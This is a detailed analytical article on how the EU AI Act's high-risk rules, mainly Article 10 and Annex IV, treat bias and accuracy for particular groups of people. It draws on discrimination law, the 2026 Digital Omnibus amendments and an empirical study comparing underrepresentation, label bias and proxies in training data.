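# Group-specific performance in the EU AI Act's high-risk rules: what the Act asks for and what it leaves undefined

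## The Act's high-risk rules and where they mention groups of people

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, sets transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic media, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Apart from the bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Such a system can work well on average but badly for some of the people it assesses, for example older applicants or members of an ethnic minority. To address this, the high-risk rules require the companies that provide these systems to examine their data for bias, to record how accurate the system is for particular groups and, in some circumstances, to pass that information on to customers. The rules do not define bias or fairness,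 prescribe a measure, or limit how large a gap between groups may be.

In July 2026, an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules and rewrote parts of them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together, article by article.

### What makes a system high-risk

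Classification depends on what a system is for, and hardly at all on how it works. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Annex I laws cover medical devices, toys and lifts, among other products. Software that looks for tumours in scans would typically be high-risk under this rule. For cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the Act leaves most of the requirements to each sector's own legislation.

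Article 6(2) adds uses that need no physical product. Annex III lists them in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Under employment, for example, it names systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under essential services, it names systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, score creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients.

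A provider can argue that a listed system should be exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their work performance, finances or behaviour, so most tools that score or rank individuals remain high-risk. In *It's complicated*, a legal analysis of the Act for computer scientists, Meding (2025) reports a 2021 European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, and notes that other scholars have questioned it.

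### Providers, deployers and the proof of compliance

The Act divides responsibilities mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both. A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

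Most duties fall on the provider, and most of those apply before the system is sold. The provider must run a risk management process (Article 9), govern its training and test data (Article 10), write the technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV), supply instructions for use (Article 13) and reach an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). Article 9(8) requires it to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it sets itself beforehand. These only have to suit the system's intended purpose.

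The provider then has to show that the system meets these requirements, which EU product law calls conformity assessment. For every Annex III area except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that the development process matches that documentation. Biometric systems need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications described below. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment already required under the product law. After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. It keeps the documentation for ten years in case an authority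 asks for it.

Nobody outside the provider has to read a hiring or credit tool's accuracy figures for women or older people before the tool goes on sale. An authority may later demand the file containing those figures, and the provider must then be able to defend its contents.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make that defence easier. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a technical standard for a legal requirement. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives any system that follows it a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the requirement. In practice, an authority that doubts the system must then show what is wrong with it. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must describe in detail how it has met the requirements, under point 7 of Annex IV. If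 the organisations don't deliver a standard, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

Much of the Act's vagueness comes from its drafters' decision to leave the engineering detail to standards. Meding expects the methods for checking discrimination to come from the standards process, but warns that a standards committee has to stay within the Act's wording and that a standard can create a false sense of safety.

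### The dates, and why they moved

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original timetable started the rules for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by a think tank on data policy, Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It has been in force since 27 July. The new dates are:

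- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and welfare;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the new date to delays in standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and the establishment of national authorities to supervise the rules. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. Providers would have had to test for bias before the standard on how to do so existed. Future of Privacy Forum found that, around the time the Omnibus was published, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single contact point for the Act. Three more countries were waiting for final domestic decisions.

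Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer, or permanently. Under Article 111(2), a system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a model before that date may go on selling identical copies. A CV-screening tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market indefinitely without any record of its accuracy by group, as long as the provider does not change its design significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A related provision, the new Article 4a, already applies. It lets organisations process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

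### Where the rules refer to groups

Seven provisions create duties that concern particular persons or groups. The table gives the key words of each, from the amended text as Osborne Clarke sets it out.

| Provision | Operative words | Who must act | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(9), risk management | Consider whether the system is "likely to have an adverse impact" on minors and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups" | Provider | Authorities on request, through the account of risk management in the technical documentation; a notified body where one takes part |
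| Article 10(3), data | Data sets need "appropriate statistical properties", "where applicable" also for the "groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used | Provider | Authorities on request, through the description of the data in the technical documentation; a notified body where one takes part |
| Article 13(3)(b)(v), instructions for use | "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" | Provider | Deployers; also users of the EU database for most Annex III systems, though not in law enforcement or migration |
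| Article 27(1), fundamental rights impact assessment | The "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the "specific risks of harm" to them | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services; also deployers of credit scoring and of life and health insurance pricing | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results from the deployer |
| Annex IV, point 2(b), technical documentation | Design choices and "assumptions made, including with regard to persons or groups of persons" | Provider | Authorities on request; a notified body where one takes part |
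| Annex IV, point 2(g), technical documentation | The metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts", with test reports | Provider | As for point 2(b) |
| Annex IV, point 3, technical documentation | "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" | Provider | As for point 2(b) |

The table includes point 2(g), which does not contain the word "group", because discrimination always involves a comparison with other people. Article 7(2) also mentions groups, but it applies only to the Commission, which must consider whether a use could disproportionately harm one group before adding it to Annex III.

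The provisions demand different things. Article 13(3)(b)(v) and points 2(g) and 3 of Annex IV concern how the finished system performs, which a provider can establish only by testing it. Article 9(9) and Article 27 call for a judgement about likely harm, Article 10(3) concerns the make-up of the data, and point 2(b) of Annex IV concerns what the designers assumed. Providers, or deployers under Article 27, could meet these last four duties without comparing the system's results for two groups of people.

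The technical documentation must cover accuracy by group, but it goes to authorities. Deployers, which make the decisions about people, receive group figures only "when appropriate", and the Act does not define when that is. Deployers must also base their Article 27 impact assessment partly on the information the provider gives them under Article 13. A welfare office that wants to know whether a system treats disabled claimants worse may therefore have to start from instructions that contain nothing on the subject.

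The Act does not list the groups. Article 13 and point 3 of Annex IV refer to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so the relevant groups depend on the system's purpose. The wording does not limit them to groups that discrimination law protects. For a recruitment tool, applicants with foreign diplomas could well be a relevant group, although a foreign diploma is not in itself a protected characteristic.

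Article 15, the provision on accuracy, does not mention groups. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and has the provider declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. If a system correctly assesses 95 percent of 900 applicants from a majority group and 60 percent of 100 applicants from a minority group, its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent. A provider that declares only this overall figure meets the literal requirement of Article 15(3). Disclosure of the 60 percent figure depends on Annex IV or Article 13. Article 15(4) addresses bias, but only for systems that continue learning in use, where biased outputs can return as training data.

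### Defined and undefined terms

Article 3 defines about seventy terms. It defines "performance" as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", but it does not define bias, fairness, group or accuracy. Meding searched the whole Act for the vocabulary of discrimination, fairness, bias and fundamental rights, and found that most of the relevant provisions concern high-risk systems. Meding adds that there is no common understanding of "bias" outside the Act either. The scope of "possible biases" in Article 10 is therefore a matter of interpretation.

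The Act's definition of performance gives limited help because it depends on the system's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and documentation. If a provider states that its hiring tool predicts which recruits will stay for two years, performance for women means how well the tool predicts this for women. If the stated purpose is to find the candidates that a company's recruiters would have chosen, performance means agreement with those recruiters. If the recruiters prefer men, a tool that copies this preference performs well.

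Fairness appears in recital 27, in the Act's preamble. The recital lists the seven principles of the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, and describes them as non-binding (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). One of the principles is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it creates no duty of its own. Fairness is not a specific legal term in EU law generally, as Meding points out, and the nearest legal concept is non-discrimination.

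### Discrimination in EU law

That concept does have binding force, and Article 10 refers to it directly in its mention of biases that may "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". The prohibition itself is in older legislation, chiefly the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and a set of equality directives, and has two main forms.

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A recruitment system that deducts points from applicants because they are over 50 discriminates directly. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and the only defences are the exceptions the legislation expressly provides.

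Indirect discrimination starts from a rule that looks neutral. Suppose the system gives extra points for an unbroken employment record. Women interrupt their careers to care for children more often than men do, so the rule puts them at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the employer can justify it objectively, by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The employer might succeed if the job depends on recent practice in a fast-changing technique, but probably not if it is a warehouse job.

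When AI systems discriminate, they mostly do so indirectly. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, explain that algorithms typically disadvantage a group through proxies, variables that correlate with a protected characteristic, even when that characteristic is absent from the data. For example, a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin, and a gap in a CV can stand in for motherhood.

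Article 21 of the Charter lists these protected grounds: sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age and sexual orientation. Meding reads this list as closed, but the Charter introduces it with "such as", which suggests that other grounds can also be protected. The directives are narrower. Directive 2000/43/EC covers racial and ethnic origin, while Directive 2000/78/EC adds grounds such as age and disability but applies only to employment. The relevant grounds can therefore differ between a hiring tool and a credit model. It also remains open whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination, which arises from a combination of grounds such as age and sex, as a separate form of discrimination.

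Many discrimination cases begin with a measured difference between groups, but that difference does not decide them. For example, an employer's system might shortlist 60 of 200 applicants from the ethnic majority (30 percent) and 30 of 200 from a minority (15 percent) because the employer requires near-native fluency in the national language. With the same selection rates, that requirement may be justified for court interpreters and unjustified for night cleaners.

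Such a gap can shift the burden of proof. Under Article 8 of Directive 2000/43/EC, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and Grazioso and colleagues note that a statistical disparity may be such a fact. The employer must then prove that it has not broken the principle of equal treatment. Equal rates do not rule out discrimination, since a system that shortlists 15 percent of both groups may still have rejected a particular applicant because of ethnic origin. In medicine, equal rates can be the wrong goal, because if an illness is more common in one sex, an accurate diagnostic system will flag it more often in that sex.

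The directives also define indirect discrimination by the disadvantage that a practice "would" cause, so a court can find discrimination before anyone has suffered it. Test results from before a system's launch, including the figures that a provider records for the AI Act, are therefore legally relevant. The Act regulates AI systems as products, and its high-risk requirements bind the companies that build and use them. A rejected applicant who wants to challenge the outcome as discriminatory still relies mainly on equality law. Equality law does not supply the numerical threshold missing from the Act, because courts decide case by case whether a disadvantage is "particular" and whether it is justified.

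## Article 10: looking for bias in the data

Article 10, which governs data, refers to discrimination law more directly than any other high-risk rule. It covers training data, which a system learns from; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they use for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale. A bank with records of 100,000 past loans might use 80,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. For a system that learns nothing from data, such as a scoring formula that experts wrote by hand, paragraph 6 applies the quality rules only to the testing data.

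In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, paragraph 2 requires data governance practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" and lists eight matters they must cover, two of which concern bias. Under point (f), the provider must examine its data sets for "possible biases" that are likely to cause one of three kinds of harm. Under point (g), it must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it has found.

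### "Possible biases" and the three harms

Definitions of bias from outside the Act differ on where to look for it. Meding adopts one from a 2021 Commission document, which defines biases as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". On that definition, bias shows only once a system runs. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, follow the International Organization for Standardization in defining data bias as a property of the data that, if unaddressed, leads a system to work better for some groups than for others. A provider can start looking for this kind of bias before building a system. Researchers also disagree on how many types of bias there are. Meding cites classifications with two, five and 21 categories.

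Point (f) covers biases likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Only the last of these depends on discrimination law. If a system trained on scans from one manufacturer's machines misses tumours at hospitals that use another's, the bias affects health even though it has nothing to do with ethnic origin or sex. A benefits tool that wrongly rejects people who move house often could affect their right to social assistance, although moving house is not a protected characteristic. Prohibited discrimination includes indirect discrimination, so the provider also has to consider neutral-looking variables such as postcodes.

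The word "likely" means that the provider has to predict from its data how the finished system will affect people. Meding doubts that this is feasible for larger models, whose individual outputs are very hard or impossible to predict. It is also hard to predict whether a disadvantage will amount to indirect discrimination, because that depends partly on the deployer's justification, and a software vendor often doesn't know who the deployer will be.

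Point (g) requires providers to act on bias, but not to remove all of it. Its wording is odd, since it calls for measures to "detect" biases that the provider has already identified under point (f). Meding suspects that the drafters had fairness metrics in mind. Those metrics compare a system's outputs across groups, whereas Article 10 covers the data that goes into the system. Researchers have done much less work on finding and correcting bias in that data, so a team looking for help with point (g) will mostly find methods designed for outputs.

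### Representative of whom?

Paragraph 3 requires data sets to suit the system's purpose, be "sufficiently representative" and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, "where applicable", for the persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is to be used, as far as its purpose requires.

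A data set can only be representative of a particular population, and Article 10 does not explicitly specify which one. Suppose people born abroad make up 20 percent of a city's residents, 12 percent of a bank's loan applicants and 5 percent of its past borrowers. A training set with 5 percent foreign-born borrowers would match the bank's past borrowers. The wording of paragraph 3 points to the applicants, because they are the people the model will score, but the bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to. The applicants are not a neutral benchmark either, because some residents may have decided not to apply after hearing that the bank rejects people like them. Applicants are still the easiest choice to defend from the text, but a careful provider would record all three figures, because the differences between them are a sign of possible bias.

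Vendors may also not know the setting in which a system will be used when they build it. A CV-screening tool trained on Dutch applications may misread Portuguese qualifications. Paragraph 3 helps a little by allowing providers to meet the standard with a combination of data sets. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(4), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out. They must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it.

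"Sufficiently" could plausibly mean either proportionate or large enough to support a conclusion. On the first reading, a group that forms 2 percent of applicants should form about 2 percent of the data. In a test set of 5,000 people, that group would have 100 members. If the system assesses 80 of them correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 2,000 members and the same accuracy, it would be about 2 points. A provider that wants to know how its system treats a small group therefore has to overrepresent that group in its test data, which Article 10 allows but does not clearly require.

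The provider also chooses which groups to examine. "Where applicable" presumably excuses systems that do not assess people, such as software that controls a water network, but it is hard to see how it could excuse a hiring tool. The provider decides whether to examine only women and older people as separate groups, or older women as well. Two sexes, three age bands and five categories of ethnic origin make 30 intersectional groups, many of them tiny.

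Finally, Article 10 sets no figure for how large a bias has to be to count. A single figure would have caused problems too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis, shows that fixed thresholds flag differences in small intersectional groups that are essentially noise and miss real differences in larger groups. The thesis proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size, with an explicit zone where there is too little data to support any finding. Such a test can establish that a gap is probably real, but whether a real gap of three points is acceptable in a credit model remains a legal and political judgement.

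### How the wording changed

The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), covered bias much more briefly than the text now in force and set much stricter requirements for data quality. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, 10(2)(f) | "examination in view of possible biases", with no further qualification | Only biases likely to cause one of the three harms, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" |
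| Action on bias, 10(2)(g) | None | "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" |
| Data quality, 10(3) | "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | "sufficiently representative"; free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
| Groups of persons, 10(3) | "appropriate statistical properties", "where applicable" for groups | Nearly identical |
| Setting, 10(4) | Geographical, behavioural or functional | Also contextual |

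Parliament's position of June 2023 already contained much of the change. According to *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, it tied the examination for bias to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, mentioned feedback loops and asked for data that was "sufficiently representative". The Digital Omnibus of 2026 left paragraphs 2 to 4 unchanged but moved the permission to use sensitive data from Article 10 to Article 4a.

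The legislators were sensible to relax the data-quality requirement, because no large data set is free of errors. The proposal would have required providers to examine their data for every kind of bias, harmful or not, but not to correct any of it. The final text covers fewer biases but requires providers to act on them. The legislators barely changed the clause on groups in three years of negotiation and did not specify which groups it refers to.

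### Inputs, outputs and feedback loops

Point (f) applies to training, validation and testing data, so Meding reads it as requiring providers, "under a strict interpretation", to examine only those data sets. On this view, the Act regulates biased outputs only in Article 15(4), and only for systems that continue learning after release. Meding finds it unclear why the Act treats inputs and outputs inconsistently, and concludes that general discrimination law still has to deal with most discriminatory outputs.

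Point (f) can also be read more widely, to cover biases in how a system behaves. The biases that matter under it are those likely to "lead to discrimination", and data does not discriminate against anyone until a system acts on it. Paragraph 6, which covers systems that learn nothing from data, offers some support too. Flawed testing data cannot make such a system biased but can hide its bias, so examining that data makes sense only as a way of finding out how the system behaves. According to Recital 67, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, biases may be inherent in the data or arise when a system is in real-world use. Recital 9 of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the provider's duty as detecting, preventing and correcting biases, without limiting it to biases in data.

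The narrow reading fits the words of the Article better, and recitals cannot override them. Under either reading, a provider has to test its finished system under Article 9 and document "potentially discriminatory impacts" under Annex IV. The readings differ on what it must then fix. Suppose a lender's data is sound, but its developers choose a cut-off score that rejects nearly everyone with a short credit history, including most recent migrants. If point (g) covers only faults in the data, it does not require the provider to address the cut-off. That leaves equality law and the general duty under Article 9 to manage risks to fundamental rights, which permits any remaining risk "judged to be acceptable". The choice of reading may also affect how far a provider can use sensitive data in testing, since Article 4a refers back to points (f) and (g).

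Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a welfare office might serve two districts of 1,000 claimants each, with errors in 5 percent of claims in both. It inspects 200 claims in the first district and finds 10 errors, and inspects 100 in the second and finds 5. A system that learns from the number of errors found will rate the first district as twice as risky and send more inspectors there. They will find even more errors, so the next round of data will appear to confirm the rating. If one ethnic group is concentrated in the first district, its members will face more inspections even though they make no more mistakes than anyone else.

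For systems that "continue to learn" after release, the provider must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops and address any that arise. This duty is stronger than the "appropriate measures" of Article 10, but it applies to fewer systems. Many products do not learn continuously. Instead, the vendor retrains them once a year on customers' decisions and ships an update. Whether such a product "continues to learn" is debatable, but its new training data falls under point (f) in any case, which specifically covers this situation in its closing words. The harder case is a system that never changes but whose recommendations decide whom a company hires, and so shape the records from which another vendor's product will learn. In a Stanford working paper, Deman (2026) places feedback loops among the biases of the use stage, together with automation bias, the tendency to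 over-rely on a machine's output. Examining data before launch cannot fully reveal these biases.

### Which data biases do the damage

Articles 10(3) and 10(4) put most of their weight on representativeness. Ceccon and colleagues tested whether that is where the danger lies. They compared three kinds of data bias:

- underrepresentation, where the training data contains too few members of a group;
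- label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong to the group's disadvantage, as when doctors have failed to diagnose sick women;
- proxies, features from which a model can work out who belongs to the group.

The researchers used seven public data sets, five of tabular records and two of medical images. They set aside a random test set from each and left it unchanged. They then damaged the remaining data in controlled amounts, either by deleting members of the disadvantaged group or by changing some of the group's positive labels to negative, for example from "good credit risk" to "bad". They trained models on the damaged data and measured the gap in true positive rates between groups on the test set. If a model approves 80 of 100 creditworthy older applicants and 70 of 100 creditworthy younger ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

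The table shows the average gaps in percentage points, for logistic regression on the records and neural networks on the images. Proxy strength is the probability that a second model, given only the other features, can tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 means the second model does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right.

| Data set and disadvantaged group | Group's share of data | Gap, data undamaged | Gap, group deleted | Gap, 20% of positive labels changed | Gap, all positive labels changed | Proxy strength |
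|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes), women | 32% | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 52% | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), Black defendants | 40% | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (US communities), non-white | 42% | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (US employment), non-white | 11% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German (bank loans), 25 or younger | 19% | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
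| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 46% | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 14% | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Deleting a group entirely from the training data widened the gap statistically significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, both involving women. The gap shrank for unmarried people. Changing a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap significantly in four of the comparisons. The study's other models and fairness metrics gave broadly similar results.

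Whether a group was in the data at all probably mattered so little because the same features predicted the outcome in both groups, so what a model learned from one also applied to the other. Representation should matter more where the predictive features differ, for instance where a disease produces different symptoms in men and women.

Proxies explain much of the variation in the harm from false labels. In the Adult data, a model can easily identify women from their other features and learns to give them lower scores. In Folktables, it can hardly distinguish the groups, and false labels lower the true positive rate for both, which partly explains why the gap stays small. Removing the strongest proxies one by one reduced the harm from label bias to the disadvantaged group relative to the other.

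More caution is needed with Ceccon and colleagues' argument that, when label bias is mild, it may be better to leave a disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether. When a fifth of positive labels were changed, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the reduction was smaller than the variation between repetitions. The exception was the result for unmarried people, a reduction of 13 points, give or take 6. The label errors were also artificial, most of the data is American, and the test sets were "unbiased" only in the sense that nobody had altered them. If the original records of reoffending reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, the test data will reflect it too.

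Even so, the results count against balancing the data as a response to Article 10. Unmarried people form just over half of the Adult data, and the gap between them and married people is 36 points. Non-white people form 11 percent of Folktables, and the gap between them and white people is 5 points. A check on group shares would have flagged Folktables and missed the larger gap in Adult. Balancing also can't correct wrong labels. Suppose managers failed to recognise one in five of the women who did good work. If an employer doubles the number of women in its training data using the same personnel files, one in five good workers among the added women will also be mislabelled. If the test data comes from those files too, the system's predictions will match the managers' judgements and look accurate.

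Point (d) of Article 10(2) gets less attention than points (f) and (g) but is a better starting point, because it requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Managers' ratings, for example, may be recorded without error and still be a poor measure of work. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers find and compare several possible target outcomes, such as ratings, output and length of service. They also advise prioritising testing over training when well-labelled data about disadvantaged groups are scarce, and warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

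To make the examination repeatable, they propose a "data bias profile" with one number for each kind of bias. For representation, it is the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's share, which is 0.78 for Folktables. For proxies, it is the proxy strength in the table. For label bias, it is what they call separation difference. They train a model and measure how reliably it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones, first within each group and then across groups, comparing advantaged positives against disadvantaged negatives and the reverse. The separation difference is the average of the two differences, and it tends to rise when a group's labels are unreliable.

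In nearly all the data sets, each number changed with the kind of bias it was meant to measure and hardly at all with the others, although separation difference barely changed on Compas. The profile needs no clean reference data, so it is practical for a provider that has only its own records. However, it has no thresholds and may be unable to distinguish a faulty record from a real difference between groups. A provider could include the profile in its technical documentation as evidence that it had looked for bias, but not as proof that the data was good enough.

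### Building on another company's model

Many providers cannot examine the training data for bias because they have no access to it. A recruitment software company, for example, may send each CV to a general-purpose language model for scoring without ever having seen the text the model was trained on.

It is unclear whether Article 10 covers that text. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which on a literal reading includes everything the language model learned from. The company could argue that it trains nothing itself, so under paragraph 6 only the rules on testing data apply to it. Relying on that argument alone would be unwise, because point (h) requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and say how they can be addressed. Training data that the provider cannot inspect looks like such a gap.

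Article 25(4) is meant to help by requiring the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus rewrote it to expressly cover suppliers of an "AI model" as well as suppliers of systems, tools, services and components. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

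The paragraph requires an agreement but does not specify what the agreement must say about bias, and it does not give the provider an express right to inspect training data. A small company negotiating with a large model developer may get little more than the standard documentation. The company could reasonably ask for the sources, languages and dates of the training data, any results by group the developer already has, and notice before the model changes.

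Article 25(2) is more specific, but it covers a different situation, in which someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by marketing a general office assistant as a tool for screening applicants. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated in advance that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use.

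Whatever the contract says, the provider can examine the data it controls, which are its test set, the examples in its instructions to the model and any data it uses for further training. It can also test the model from outside, since Meding notes that some fairness methods need only "black box" access, with no view of the model's interior. The recruitment company could submit CVs whose quality experienced recruiters have already judged and compare true positive rates by group, or submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Such tests can expose a gap, but they rarely show whether it comes from the supplier's data, the supplier's later adjustments or the company's own instructions. Under *Recital 67*, providers may also use third parties that offer certified services for verifying data governance and the integrity of data sets. A model developer might show an independent verifier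 records that it would not show a customer.

### Does the wording need to be this open?

The best argument for vague rules is that discrimination depends on context. A data set without men is a fault in a hiring tool but not in a system that reads cervical smears. Meding makes a related point about fairness metrics: an apparently objective number has to be interpreted for each application, and some metrics cannot be satisfied together. Rights under the Charter also have to be weighed case by case. A law that fixed one measure for all eight areas of Annex III would have been wrong in several of them. The figures of Ceccon and colleagues also support this argument, since a minimum share for each group, probably the simplest rule to write, would have revealed very little about the gaps they found.

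But a provider needs to know what the law requires before it ships a product. Ceccon and colleagues accept that vague rules are flexible, but say they leave practitioners with legal risk and no clear outline of lawful practice. Vague rules also help less scrupulous developers. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which developers choose whichever metric makes their system look fair. Article 10 permits something similar with data. Two vendors could have the same hiring tool and the same records, but one could compare its data with the resident population and find older women missing, while the other compares it with past hires and finds nothing wrong. Both could say they had examined their data for possible biases.

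The argument from context justifies the Act's lack of a threshold, but not its failure to specify a procedure. Whatever the application, the legislators could have required providers to name the groups they examined and the population they used for comparison, explain why they trust their labels, and say whether they also checked the system's outputs. These requirements would have let an authority compare one provider's examination with another's without fixing in advance how much bias is too much.

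## Annex IV: accuracy by group in the technical documentation

However a provider looks for bias, it has to put its test results in writing. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to complete technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give authorities and notified bodies the information to check this "in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including accuracy figures for groups.

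### What goes into the file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* has nine points. Four parts of it bear on how a system treats different groups:

- Point 2(b) covers design. The provider explains its main design choices, its assumptions about the people on whom it intends the system to be used, what the system "is designed to optimise for", and any trade-offs in the way it has met the high-risk requirements.
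- Point 2(g) covers testing. The provider describes its test data and procedures and gives its metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". It adds the test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible.
- Point 3 covers capabilities and limitations, including "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" and the overall expected accuracy. The provider also sets out foreseeable sources of discrimination.
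- Point 4 is a single line, which asks why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system.

For a CV-screening tool, the design part should state what the developers trained it to predict, such as recruiters' ratings, and what they assumed about applicants, such as an unbroken work history. Readers need this information to interpret the accuracy figures.

The word "all" in point 2(g) restricts the fairness hacking that Meding describes. A provider that tests its tool with five fairness metrics and advertises the one with the smallest gap still has to keep the other four reports in the file. However, a provider that suspects a test would give a bad result can avoid documenting that result by not running the test.

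### Accuracy and discriminatory impacts

Point 3 and point 2(g) require different things. A degree of accuracy describes a single group, for example that a tool assesses 80 percent of older applicants correctly, while identifying a discriminatory impact requires comparing groups. Point 2(g) lists such impacts separately from accuracy, so the legislators presumably did not think accuracy figures alone would reveal them.

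The Act defines neither term. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of decisions that are correct, but usage varies among specialists. Grazioso and colleagues found that some researchers use "overall accuracy" for a measure based on true positive rates, while others use almost the same name for a sum of precision figures. A provider could therefore read "degrees of accuracy" narrowly, as the share of correct decisions, or broadly, as covering each kind of error. Article 15 gives the broad reading some support because it refers to accuracy metrics in the plural.

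The phrase "potentially discriminatory impacts" also doesn't specify whether the gap that matters is in selection rates, error rates or something else. Because of the word "potentially", the provider doesn't have to decide whether a court would find a gap justified.

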